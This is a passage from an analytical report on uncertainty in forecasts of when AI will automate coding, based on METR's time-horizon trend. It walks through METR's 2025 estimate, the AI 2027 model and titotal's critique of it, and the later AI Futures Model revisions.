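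The rule holds only if computing power, rather than labour, limits research. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers speed up progress more and more without extra computing power. Including human researchers changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change it much more, because their numbers can grow far faster than a company's staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, suggests that this has already begun. The rule is therefore least reliable when automated research is close.

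### How late an acceleration becomes visible

More data will eventually show which curve is right, though perhaps too late to be useful. Suppose d is 0.9 from the start of the worked example. After one year, the horizon is only 1.4 times as long as under exponential growth, a smaller difference than the usual error in one model's horizon. The ratio reaches 2 after about 15 months and 13 after two years, and the horizon is infinite after three years.

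METR would also need tasks long enough to reveal the difference. After one year on the d = 0.9 curve, the horizon would be about 390 hours, or more than two working months. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027 because such long tasks cost so much to build and time. Without those measurements, it might be impossible to tell steady growth from a sudden rise.

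Li and colleagues calculated how early an ideal observer could detect an acceleration. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive one at a time, at random, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The arrival rate is proportional to capability raised to a power, the growth exponent. Growth is exponential if the exponent is zero, because the arrival rate is then constant, and it accelerates if the exponent is above zero.

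The observer sees the exact arrival time of every improvement and knows the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be. After a set number of improvements, they decide once whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement would raise the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ, they need about 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3) improvements when ℓ is small. An acceleration half as strong therefore takes about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect.

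The table uses a growth exponent of 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer who sees many small improvements can tell while most of the time still remains, but one who sees only doublings has less than two months left on average. METR's horizon data are closer to doublings, since its eleven record-setting models on TH1.1 were about two thirds of a doubling apart on average. A company that tracks every small improvement inside its own systems could in principle notice sooner.

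Real observers are worse off than this ideal one because they do not know how strong the acceleration would be. If it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements is enough. Even access to a company's internal records may not settle the question. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

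The model also shows why a forecaster should draw the growth exponent from a distribution instead of fixing it. With the exponent fixed at 0.39 and doubling-sized improvements, capability reaches infinity after 10 to 32 months in 90% of cases. Li and colleagues then drew the exponent from a distribution based on a published range, using a version of the model without random arrivals. In 26% of cases, capability never reached infinity. In the rest, the median wait was 17 months, but 15% of waits were longer than five years and 7% were longer than ten. Most of the very late dates come from exponents just above zero, which a single central value leaves out.

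All these results assume that improvements are independent and never negative, that the exponent stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data runs short. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. They also prove that if every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, however short, capability never reaches infinity, though it can still grow extremely fast.

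### The threshold as a distribution

Forecasters are much less sure of the threshold than of the current horizon. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for AC or whether AC would take a 100-year horizon. Raising the threshold from one working month to 125 working years, a value that forecasters have used for AC, adds 10.5 doublings, or 38 months at 3.6 months per doubling. That is nearly twice the width of the 15-to-35-month range.

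Requiring 80% success instead of 50% at the same task length adds 2.3 doublings, or about eight months, because 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The true figure could be larger or smaller, partly because "80% success" can mean either an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length or an 80% average success rate on randomly picked tasks of that length. The second is harder to reach because the hardest tasks pull the average down more than the easiest ones pull it up. On Moss's exponential curve, the one-month horizon arrives in September 2028 at 50% success, in February 2029 at 80% on typical tasks, and in October 2030 at 80% on random ones. The choice between the two meanings of 80% therefore shifts the date by 20 months on that curve. Moss wrote that it shifts dates by no more than about a year, which is roughly true of his quadratic and power-law curves.

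METR's statisticians doubted the size of this gap. For the newest model in Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss got an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa argued that METR's method is closer to the random-task meaning because it fits one curve to all the results, including those on unusually hard tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that the random-task meaning is right, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The 5-minute figure is therefore probably too low, but the adjustment for reliability is still uncertain. The range from 5 to 110 minutes spans 4.5 doublings, or 16 months at the present pace.

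METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that its suites are far too small to measure a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, 11 doublings below its 50% horizon. That figure depends almost entirely on the logistic formula, so it is a poor basis for a threshold.

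Success on benchmarks may also overstate success on real projects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the benchmark-based horizons were estimated from a general index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR. A factor of 33 would add five doublings, or 18 months. Naam also found that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, adding a constant to the threshold will not be enough, because the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time.

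If automated research requires AI to complete a year of real work with 80% reliability, multiplying that year by 5 for reliability and by 33 for real work puts the threshold at 165 working years on METR's 50% scale. This is one way to arrive at a threshold as long as 125 years, which would otherwise seem far too long for a coding job.

No one has yet directly measured how much work an AI with a given time horizon can automate. METR points out that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. To measure the effect on research speed, METR would need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

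A forecaster can still express a judgement about the threshold as a distribution, measured in doublings. If one working month is the 10th percentile and 125 working years the 90th, a lognormal distribution has a median of 3.2 working years and a standard deviation of 4.1 doublings. Each simulation run should draw one threshold and keep it. If the forecaster thinks that possibly no finite horizon is enough, some runs should have an infinite threshold, which they reach under superexponential growth but never under exponential growth.

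### A variance budget

A variance budget shows how much each input contributes to the spread of dates. This one uses the worked example and makes the following assumptions:

- The current horizon is known to within a factor of two. The doubling time has the same percentage error as METR's TH1.1 estimate, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5.
- Future progress has random shocks of half a doubling a year.
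- The factor d has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so its 95% range is about 0.9 to 1.1. For comparison, the gap between Moss's exponential and quadratic dates for 125 years corresponds to a d of about 0.94.
- The threshold is known to within a factor of eight either way at 95% confidence. A central value of one working year then means a range from six working weeks to eight years.

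For small errors, changing d changes the wait by D × N × (N − 1) / 2 times the change in d, and each extra doubling in the threshold adds D to the wait. The formulas in the previous section give the other contributions.

| Central threshold | Current horizon and doubling time | Future shocks | Growth curve | Threshold | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 16% | 8% | under 1% | 76% | 6 months |
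| One working year | 22% | 15% | 14% | 49% | 8 months |
| 125 working years | 12% | 9% | 69% | 10% | 17 months |

When the threshold is near, it is the largest source of uncertainty in the date, because growth has little time to speed up or slow down. The growth curve matters most when the threshold is far away, because its effect rises roughly with the square of the number of doublings remaining. Measurement error is never the largest source. For a threshold of one working year, removing it completely would reduce the standard deviation of the date only from 7.8 months to 6.9, so better test suites alone would not make the date much more precise.

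Each source's share of the variance depends on the assumed distributions. With the wider threshold distribution, from one working month to 125 working years, the threshold accounts for about 80% of the variance and measurement error for 7%. The variance budget also leaves out a possible slowdown in computing power. A 50% chance of the slowdown described above would by itself add a standard deviation of 16 months if the threshold is 125 working years, about 4 months if it is one working year, and nothing if it is one working month.

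The percentages are only approximate for distant thresholds, because the spread of dates is lopsided. At 125 working years, a d of 0.9 brings the date forward by 20 months, but a d of 1.1 delays it by 43. The inputs also interact. Going from one working month to 125 working years takes 38 months when d is 1, 18 months when it is 0.9 and 80 months when it is 1.1. The exact threshold therefore matters less to a forecaster who expects superexponential growth.

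The threshold a forecaster chooses may also depend on the curve. Kokotajlo noted that switching to an exponential curve would change how he interprets long horizons, and so which horizon he would require for AC. In that case, a simulation should sample the curve first, then sample the threshold from a distribution chosen for that curve. Sampling them independently could pair a curve with a threshold that the forecaster would not have chosen for it.

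### Questions to ask about a forecast

- What exactly is the threshold? It should come with a success rate, a choice of working or calendar hours, and a statement of whether it refers to benchmark tasks or real projects.
- Which inputs did the forecaster draw from a distribution, and which did they fix? A fixed growth curve or threshold contributes nothing to the range, however uncertain it is.
- What evidence supports each distribution? METR's data can support one for the doubling time, but a distribution for the threshold is mostly judgement.
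- Which inputs vary together? The current horizon and the doubling time should, and often the growth curve and the threshold too.
- What is the range conditional on? Common conditions are that computing power keeps growing at its past rate, that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and that the horizon reaches the threshold at all.

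## How METR and AI 2027 carried the error through in 2025

In spring 2025, METR and the AI Futures Project published two forecasts that set the pattern for later ones. METR forecast only when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, and its date range included nearly all of its measurement error. The AI Futures Project forecast when AI would automate coding, and its wide ranges came mostly from judgement. Because of the growth curve it chose, many of its simulated dates barely depended on the horizon METR had measured.

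### METR's date for a one-month horizon

In the March 2025 version of its time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR forecast when AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 167 working hours on software tasks. METR estimated the doubling time in this version at 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. The estimate in the revised paper is 207 days.

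METR tested how much five kinds of error could move the date. For each kind, it altered the data at random 10,000 times and recorded the date each altered dataset implied.

| Source of error | What METR changed each time |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Redrew the tasks, since the suite is small and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty |
| Attempts | Redrew the models' attempts at each task |
| Models | Redrew the models on the trend line |
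| Method | Used one of ten combinations of task weighting and regularization strength |
| Human times | Multiplied each task's time by its own random factor, based on the spread in measured times |

Combining all five gave a central estimate of late 2029 and an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. Redrawing tasks and attempts caused most of the spread. Each altered dataset gave a new trend line, so the range accounts for the correlation between errors in the line's height and slope.

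METR repeated the exercise with only the six models from 2024 and 2025. Half of the probability then fell in 2027 and early 2028, before the main range begins. METR had much less confidence in this faster trend but did not give a probability for either trend, so a reader who wanted a single range had to decide how to weight the two trends.

The test of human times covers only errors that are independent from task to task, which largely cancel out, and misses any error common to all the times. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler later found is a common error, and it would move the date by about eight months at METR's 2025 pace. The range also describes when the trend line reaches a one-month time horizon, not when a company releases a model with that horizon. If progress has random shocks of half a doubling a year, the 80% range widens from about two years to about two and a half.

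METR warns in the caption of its figure that the ranges leave out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work, and that these account for most of the authors' uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, an 80% range that included them should be at least 1.4 times as wide, or nearly three years.

AI itself could cause one such change. Kwa and colleagues thought that substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the remaining growth to one month. At 212 days per doubling, horizons take 17 months to grow from 30 hours to 167 hours, or one working month. If progress were twice as fast during that period, they would reach one month almost nine months earlier.

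METR also used only an exponential growth curve. It had tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted the past badly. An exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon with only two parameters, and METR thought more flexible curves would probably overfit data from eleven models. That is a good reason to describe the past with a simple curve, but it gives little assurance that the curve will hold for the next five years. The same paper also contains the infinite-horizon argument for faster growth.

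METR's range is nearly complete as an estimate of when the existing trend would reach one month. The paper's summary clearly states that the dates assume the trend continues and applies to real tasks.

### Why a one-month horizon is not automated research

METR chose one month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task could write large software applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long new employees take to start producing value. But Ngo was describing an AI that is good at intellectual work in general, while METR's forecast covered only software tasks, at a 50% success rate.

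METR's tasks are also less messy than research, which makes them easier for AI. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success rates by roughly 8%, so AI's success rate on a research paper could be half its rate on an average METR task of the same length, or lower. This estimate is rough because METR tested no tasks that messy.

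The horizon also depends on how easily someone can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AI systems would have 50% horizons of years to decades, and 90% horizons of hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An AI could therefore have a horizon of more than one month on one set of tasks while people still did much of the research.

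METR's wording made the distinction easy to miss. METR wrote that, if its results applied to real tasks, AI capable of "automating a month of human software development" would exist before 2032. Some forecasters then used horizons of about a month as thresholds for replacing programmers. Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of METR's paper, chose a central threshold of a month and a half for the forecast behind *AI 2027*, partly because METR's human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes.

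### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a leading company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing them, so it doesn't describe automated research. Its requirements for speed and computing power are stricter than those for the Automated Coder, which the group forecast later.

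The forecast has two methods. The first extends METR's trend to a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". The second estimates when AI will reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds time for the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland trusted the second method more, but the first depends more directly on METR's data.

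These are the inputs to the first method, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Fixed or drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Drawn |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential or slower growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | Drawn |
| Change in doubling time per doubling, if growth is not exponential | 10% | 10% | Fixed |
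| Threshold horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Drawn |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Drawn |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once the AI arrives, compared with 2024 | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Drawn |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Drawn |

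Lifland's threshold looks extreme because it adjusts for how METR measures time horizons. He thought an AI would need a six-month horizon on real work, measured against the best human programmers. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and the people it timed were less expert and did not know the projects.

Each simulation run turns these inputs into a date in five steps:

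1. Count the doublings between 15 minutes and the threshold. With the central values, this gives 16.3 for Lifland and 10 for Jurkovic.
2. Convert the doublings into months, using the curve drawn for that run.
3. Add the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.
4. Shorten the total to reflect AI's growing help with research. Half of AI progress comes from algorithms, which improve faster and faster as the AI approaches the threshold. The other half comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up.
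5. Subtract the lead of internal models.

The curve makes a large difference in the second step. These are the waits in months with all other inputs at their central values.

| Curve | Lifland's threshold | Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (each doubling 10% shorter) | 37 | 29 |
| Exponential | 73 | 45 |
| Slower (each doubling 10% longer) | 168 | 71 |

With central values, AI's help with research then cut Lifland's total by almost half. His superexponential case ended in late 2026 and his exponential case in mid-2028. His simulation gave a median of August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2033.

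Both forecasters then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Jurkovic's was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2040. AI 2027 is named after the year its team thought most likely, but the team members' medians were later. All the dates assume no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

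### Where the doubling time came from

Lifland and Jurkovic set their own range for the doubling time instead of using METR's interval. They weighed three estimates: 7 months for METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, and 2.5 months for SWE-bench Verified. From these they judged the median to be about 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days (5.6 to 8.2 months). The AI 2027 forecasters used a lognormal distribution with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Its 95% range is about 1.8 to 12.6 months, five times as wide as METR's on a logarithmic scale, so error of the size METR measured accounts for only about 4% of its variance on that scale. The extra width was reasonable because METR's interval covers only error in estimating the trend since 2019, and the forecasters also doubted whether that trend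 still held.

The distribution is also centred on much faster growth, with about 63% of its probability below METR's interval and only 23% inside it. This shift came from the two faster estimates, which METR had treated with caution.

The forecasters used the same distribution of doubling times for every growth curve, although the best estimate of the doubling time depends on the curve. If growth had been exponential since 2019, the best estimate was about seven months, and Lifland's central wait would have been 114 months instead of 73. If growth was superexponential, the recent pace was the better guide. An exponential run with a 3.5-month doubling time makes sense only if growth had recently shifted to a faster but steady rate. That was possible, but the forecasters gave exponential runs the same doubling times as superexponential ones without arguing for it.

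### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, objecting mainly to its superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 45 months, at the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold.

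Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds leaves that date unchanged. When a reader reran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the runs used other curves, which depend much more on the starting point.

titotal also found the reasons for this curve weak. The recent speed-up could have been a temporary jump or a new steady pace. The forecasters had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which would make the true trend even more superexponential. titotal replied that shorter delays make public progress look faster than the underlying progress, so the argument pointed the other way. And although the curve's effect depended heavily on the 10% figure, the forecasters had given it no range.

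titotal also ran the model's central curves backwards from 2025 and compared them with METR's measurements. The exponential version fitted tolerably, but the superexponential one fitted poorly. The model's multiplier for AI's effect on research speed fell below 1 for earlier years, which would mean that the first AI tools had slowed research down.

To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each. Both matched METR's measurements closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal therefore thought the full model was far too complicated for eleven data points, and advised readers not to base life decisions on it. titotal also complained that a graph the team had used to publicise its forecast did not come from the model.

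### The reply and the corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) accepted several of these points in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was a bug in how the code calculated AI's help with research. The code raised the speed of algorithmic progress from 1.1 to 8.5 in equal percentage steps, which made it 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to raise only the part above 1 this way, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would have made the total speed 1.87 at the halfway point.

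With central values, the bug cut the total wait by 48% instead of the intended 35%. Correcting it made the median of the time-horizon method nine months later. The correction also stopped the estimated effect of AI from falling below 1 in the past, and the superexponential curve fitted METR's data much better. The authors admitted that the good fit was largely luck, because they had not checked it before publishing. The exponential curve fitted the earliest models worse than before.

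Lifland had already revised the model in May, after comments from another critic, Peter Johnson. That revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly by treating diminishing returns to research more carefully. With the bug fixed as well, the median was November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. Together, these changes to the model's structure moved the median by 27 months, more than the width of METR's 80% range, without any new measurements.

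Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their reasoning about the growth curve had been underdeveloped, and they dropped the argument about release delays. But they now thought superexponential growth was more than 45% likely. They argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these will improve on many long tasks at once. Short tasks, they said, depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire piece by piece.

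Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling is 7% easier than the last when he compared horizons of hours with horizons of weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. These estimates suggest that a constant 10% is too high for short horizons and too low for long ones. He kept the constant because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

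The AI 2027 team agreed that many curves fit the data and that the model understated uncertainty "to some extent", and they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They defended publishing it because people have to make decisions that depend on AI's progress anyway, and they thought an imperfect model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of building such a model, but it does not make the original percentiles better supported.

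### How a curve that reaches infinity hides measurement error

Lifland's central case shows how much the effect of an error depends on the choice of curve. The waits below are in months, before adjusting for AI's help with research and other factors.

| Change to the inputs | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 37 |
| Starting horizon of 7.5 minutes | 78 | 38 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |
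| Threshold of one month | 42 | 28 |
| Threshold of 1,200 years | 104 | 41 |
| Doubling time 20% longer | 88 | 44 |

Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 4.5 months on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve, the extra doubling comes at the end, when each one takes only 4.5 × 0.9^16.3 = 0.8 months, so the same error in the horizon moves the date less than a fifth as far. The spread in dates produced by Lifland's 80% range for the threshold also shrinks, from 62 months to 13. An error in the doubling time still changes the time needed to reach the threshold by the same percentage.

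Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If the doubling from a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months, the one before it takes 5 months, so halving the starting horizon delays the date by 5 months instead of 0.8.

The right answer depends on the kind of error. If METR overrated only the newest model, AI is at an earlier point on the same curve, and the delay is about 5 months. If METR overrated every model by a factor of two, its measured pace is still correct, so the next doubling still takes 4.5 months and the date moves by only 0.8 months. Errors common to all models are a large part of METR's measurement error, so the superexponential curve makes the date less sensitive to much of that error, provided the curve is right.

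Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The wait is 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter and 28 months if each is 15% shorter. No measurement could narrow this 23-month spread in 2025, and the April forecast left it out by fixing the figure at 10%. Lifland gave the figure a range in the May revision.

### Judging the AI 2027 range

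titotal was right that the forecasters should have given the starting horizon a range, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were also right that this would have changed little. Lifland's threshold already gave the number of doublings remaining a standard deviation of 5.39. Adding a factor-of-two error in the starting horizon raises this to 5.41. Even with Jurkovic's narrower threshold, it rises only from 3.11 to 3.15.

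The stated ranges were therefore wide enough to cover METR's measurement error, though the forecasters had not calculated the ranges from that error. They also covered the corrections, since November 2029 lies well inside Lifland's original range of October 2025 to 2039. The probabilities for particular years were weaker, because the bug, the fast doubling times and the fixed 10% all affected how much probability fell before 2028.

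Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed more of their inputs than most forecasters. They published the code, gave reasons for each estimate and showed three sets of forecasts, including one from the forecasting company FutureSearch with an overall median of 2033. But the opening summary did not mention the 45% chance of superexponential growth, and only the May appendix showed how strongly the results depended on it. A reader who saw only the headline chart could easily have mistaken it for an extension of METR's measured trend.

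The part of the model that contained the bug remained its weakest. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than in April. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of that change to better modelling of AI's help with research, and less to the new data.

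## How the AI Futures Model and later forecasts carried the error through

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, uses METR's time-horizon trend only to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding. A simulation of AI research then estimates when a company will have such an AI. New METR data helped bring the authors' median dates forward by about a year and a half in early 2026, but had little to do with the width of their ranges. In August 2026, three authors using the same model gave 80% ranges of 3, 23 and 43 years.

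### From a time horizon to effective compute

The model measures capability in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, explained in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* how the horizon trend enters:

1. Simulate AI progress as if humans did all the research. This gives the frontier's effective compute on each date.
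2. Match each model's horizon with the effective compute at its release. The trend over time becomes a trend over effective compute.
3. Extend that trend to the threshold horizon for AC and read off the effective compute required.
4. Fit a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It reaches 100% at the level found in step 3, and it has to match an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
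5. Simulate future research, with AI doing more and more of the coding, until effective compute reaches the required level.

After AC, the time until SAR depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, which the model treats separately.

This design lets a slowdown in computing power or a speed-up from AI change the date without changing the estimate of what AC requires. But any error in METR's trend or in the threshold becomes an error in the required effective compute.

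The median for the present doubling time was 5.5 months, or 167 days. METR's TH1.0 estimate for models released since 2023 was almost the same, at 165 days, so this input had a clear basis in data. For the threshold, which had no such basis, Kokotajlo's median was a horizon of 3 years at 80% success, and Lifland's was about 125 years. The two are 5.4 doublings apart, which would take 30 months at a constant 5.5 months each. Kwa thought both were far longer than necessary for the bottleneck in research to shift from coding to experiments and taste, and Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. The authors acknowledge that only some of the parameters rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

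A test by the developers shows that judgement about the growth curve can easily outweigh a measurement. Starting from one set of values, they set the doubling difficulty growth factor to 0.99, which makes each doubling almost as difficult as the last, and AC moved to January 2040. When they instead lengthened the present doubling time to 9.5 months, AC moved to December 2039. METR's data clearly rule out a doubling time of 9.5 months since 2023, but not a factor of 0.99.

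Both forecasters then adjusted the simulation's results by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to the model's dates and widened the range in both directions.

### The April 2026 revision

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to METR's TH1.1 suite and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's TH1.1 estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is between their new medians. Kokotajlo's old median of 5.5 months, or 167 days, was just outside the new 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

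Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from 3 years to 1 year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The basic formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of 3 working years. Under exponential growth, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves 18 months, and lowering the threshold saves another 6. About three quarters of the change therefore came from the doubling time, an input that METR's data support. The real model gives different dates because it includes superexponential growth and AI help with research. But Lifland made a similar shift without reporting a change of threshold, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered more.

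The noisy measurement of Opus 4.6 affected the forecast in several places. It raised the starting horizon and supported the shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because of the model's abilities. METR's later checks suggested that the model's 12-hour horizon was too high. If so, all three inputs would be wrong in the same direction, which a simulation that draws them independently does not account for.

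### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the authors wanted an alternative to the time horizon, since they could not say which horizon AC requires. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the effective compute needed for AC. Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

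wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x today, 20x at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change | AC date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | spring 2030 |
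| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32x | September 2028 |

The alternatives come from evidence the authors weighed. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The full AI Futures Model implies the 32x figure for AC.

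Forecasts that extrapolate time horizons are uncertain mainly because researchers cannot measure which horizon AC will require. Extrapolating uplift is an improvement because most of the uncertainty is then about today's uplift, which researchers can study better. Estimates of today's uplift spread the forecast date over two and a half years, while the threshold moves it by only a few months.

The doubling time of uplift minus 1 is less certain than METR's doubling time. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the estimated doubling time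 is still correct, just as an easy task suite leaves METR's slope unchanged, but if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the estimate is too short.

The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company will have when it reaches AC.

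Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods. He had set the parameters without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because one person chose all the inputs and each method sets a single number inside a model with the same assumptions about computing power, staff and AI's help with research. An error in those assumptions would move all three dates together. The authors also concede that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, and Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

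The August update also fixed an error in the model, which had treated today's growth rates as what human researchers would achieve alone. If AI already speeds up progress by 20%, each doubling of the horizon takes 20% more growth in effective compute than this assumption implies. Even with perfect measurements from METR, the model would then understate the effective compute needed for AC and, with steady growth, underestimate the wait by about a sixth.

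### Three ranges from one model

In August the three authors published these forecasts for AC. Each author chose their own weights for combining the methods, and the forecasts include manual adjustments. The waits are measured from mid-August 2026.

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Waits in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 5, 15, 44 |
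| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 5, 29, 281 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 10, 41, 530 |

The three authors' 10th percentiles are five months apart, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Measurement error cannot explain this, because all three had the same measurements. In the worked example for a one-year horizon, error in METR's data and modest shocks to progress gave a 13-month range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which is a third of Kokotajlo's range, a twentieth of Halstead's and a fortieth of Lifland's.

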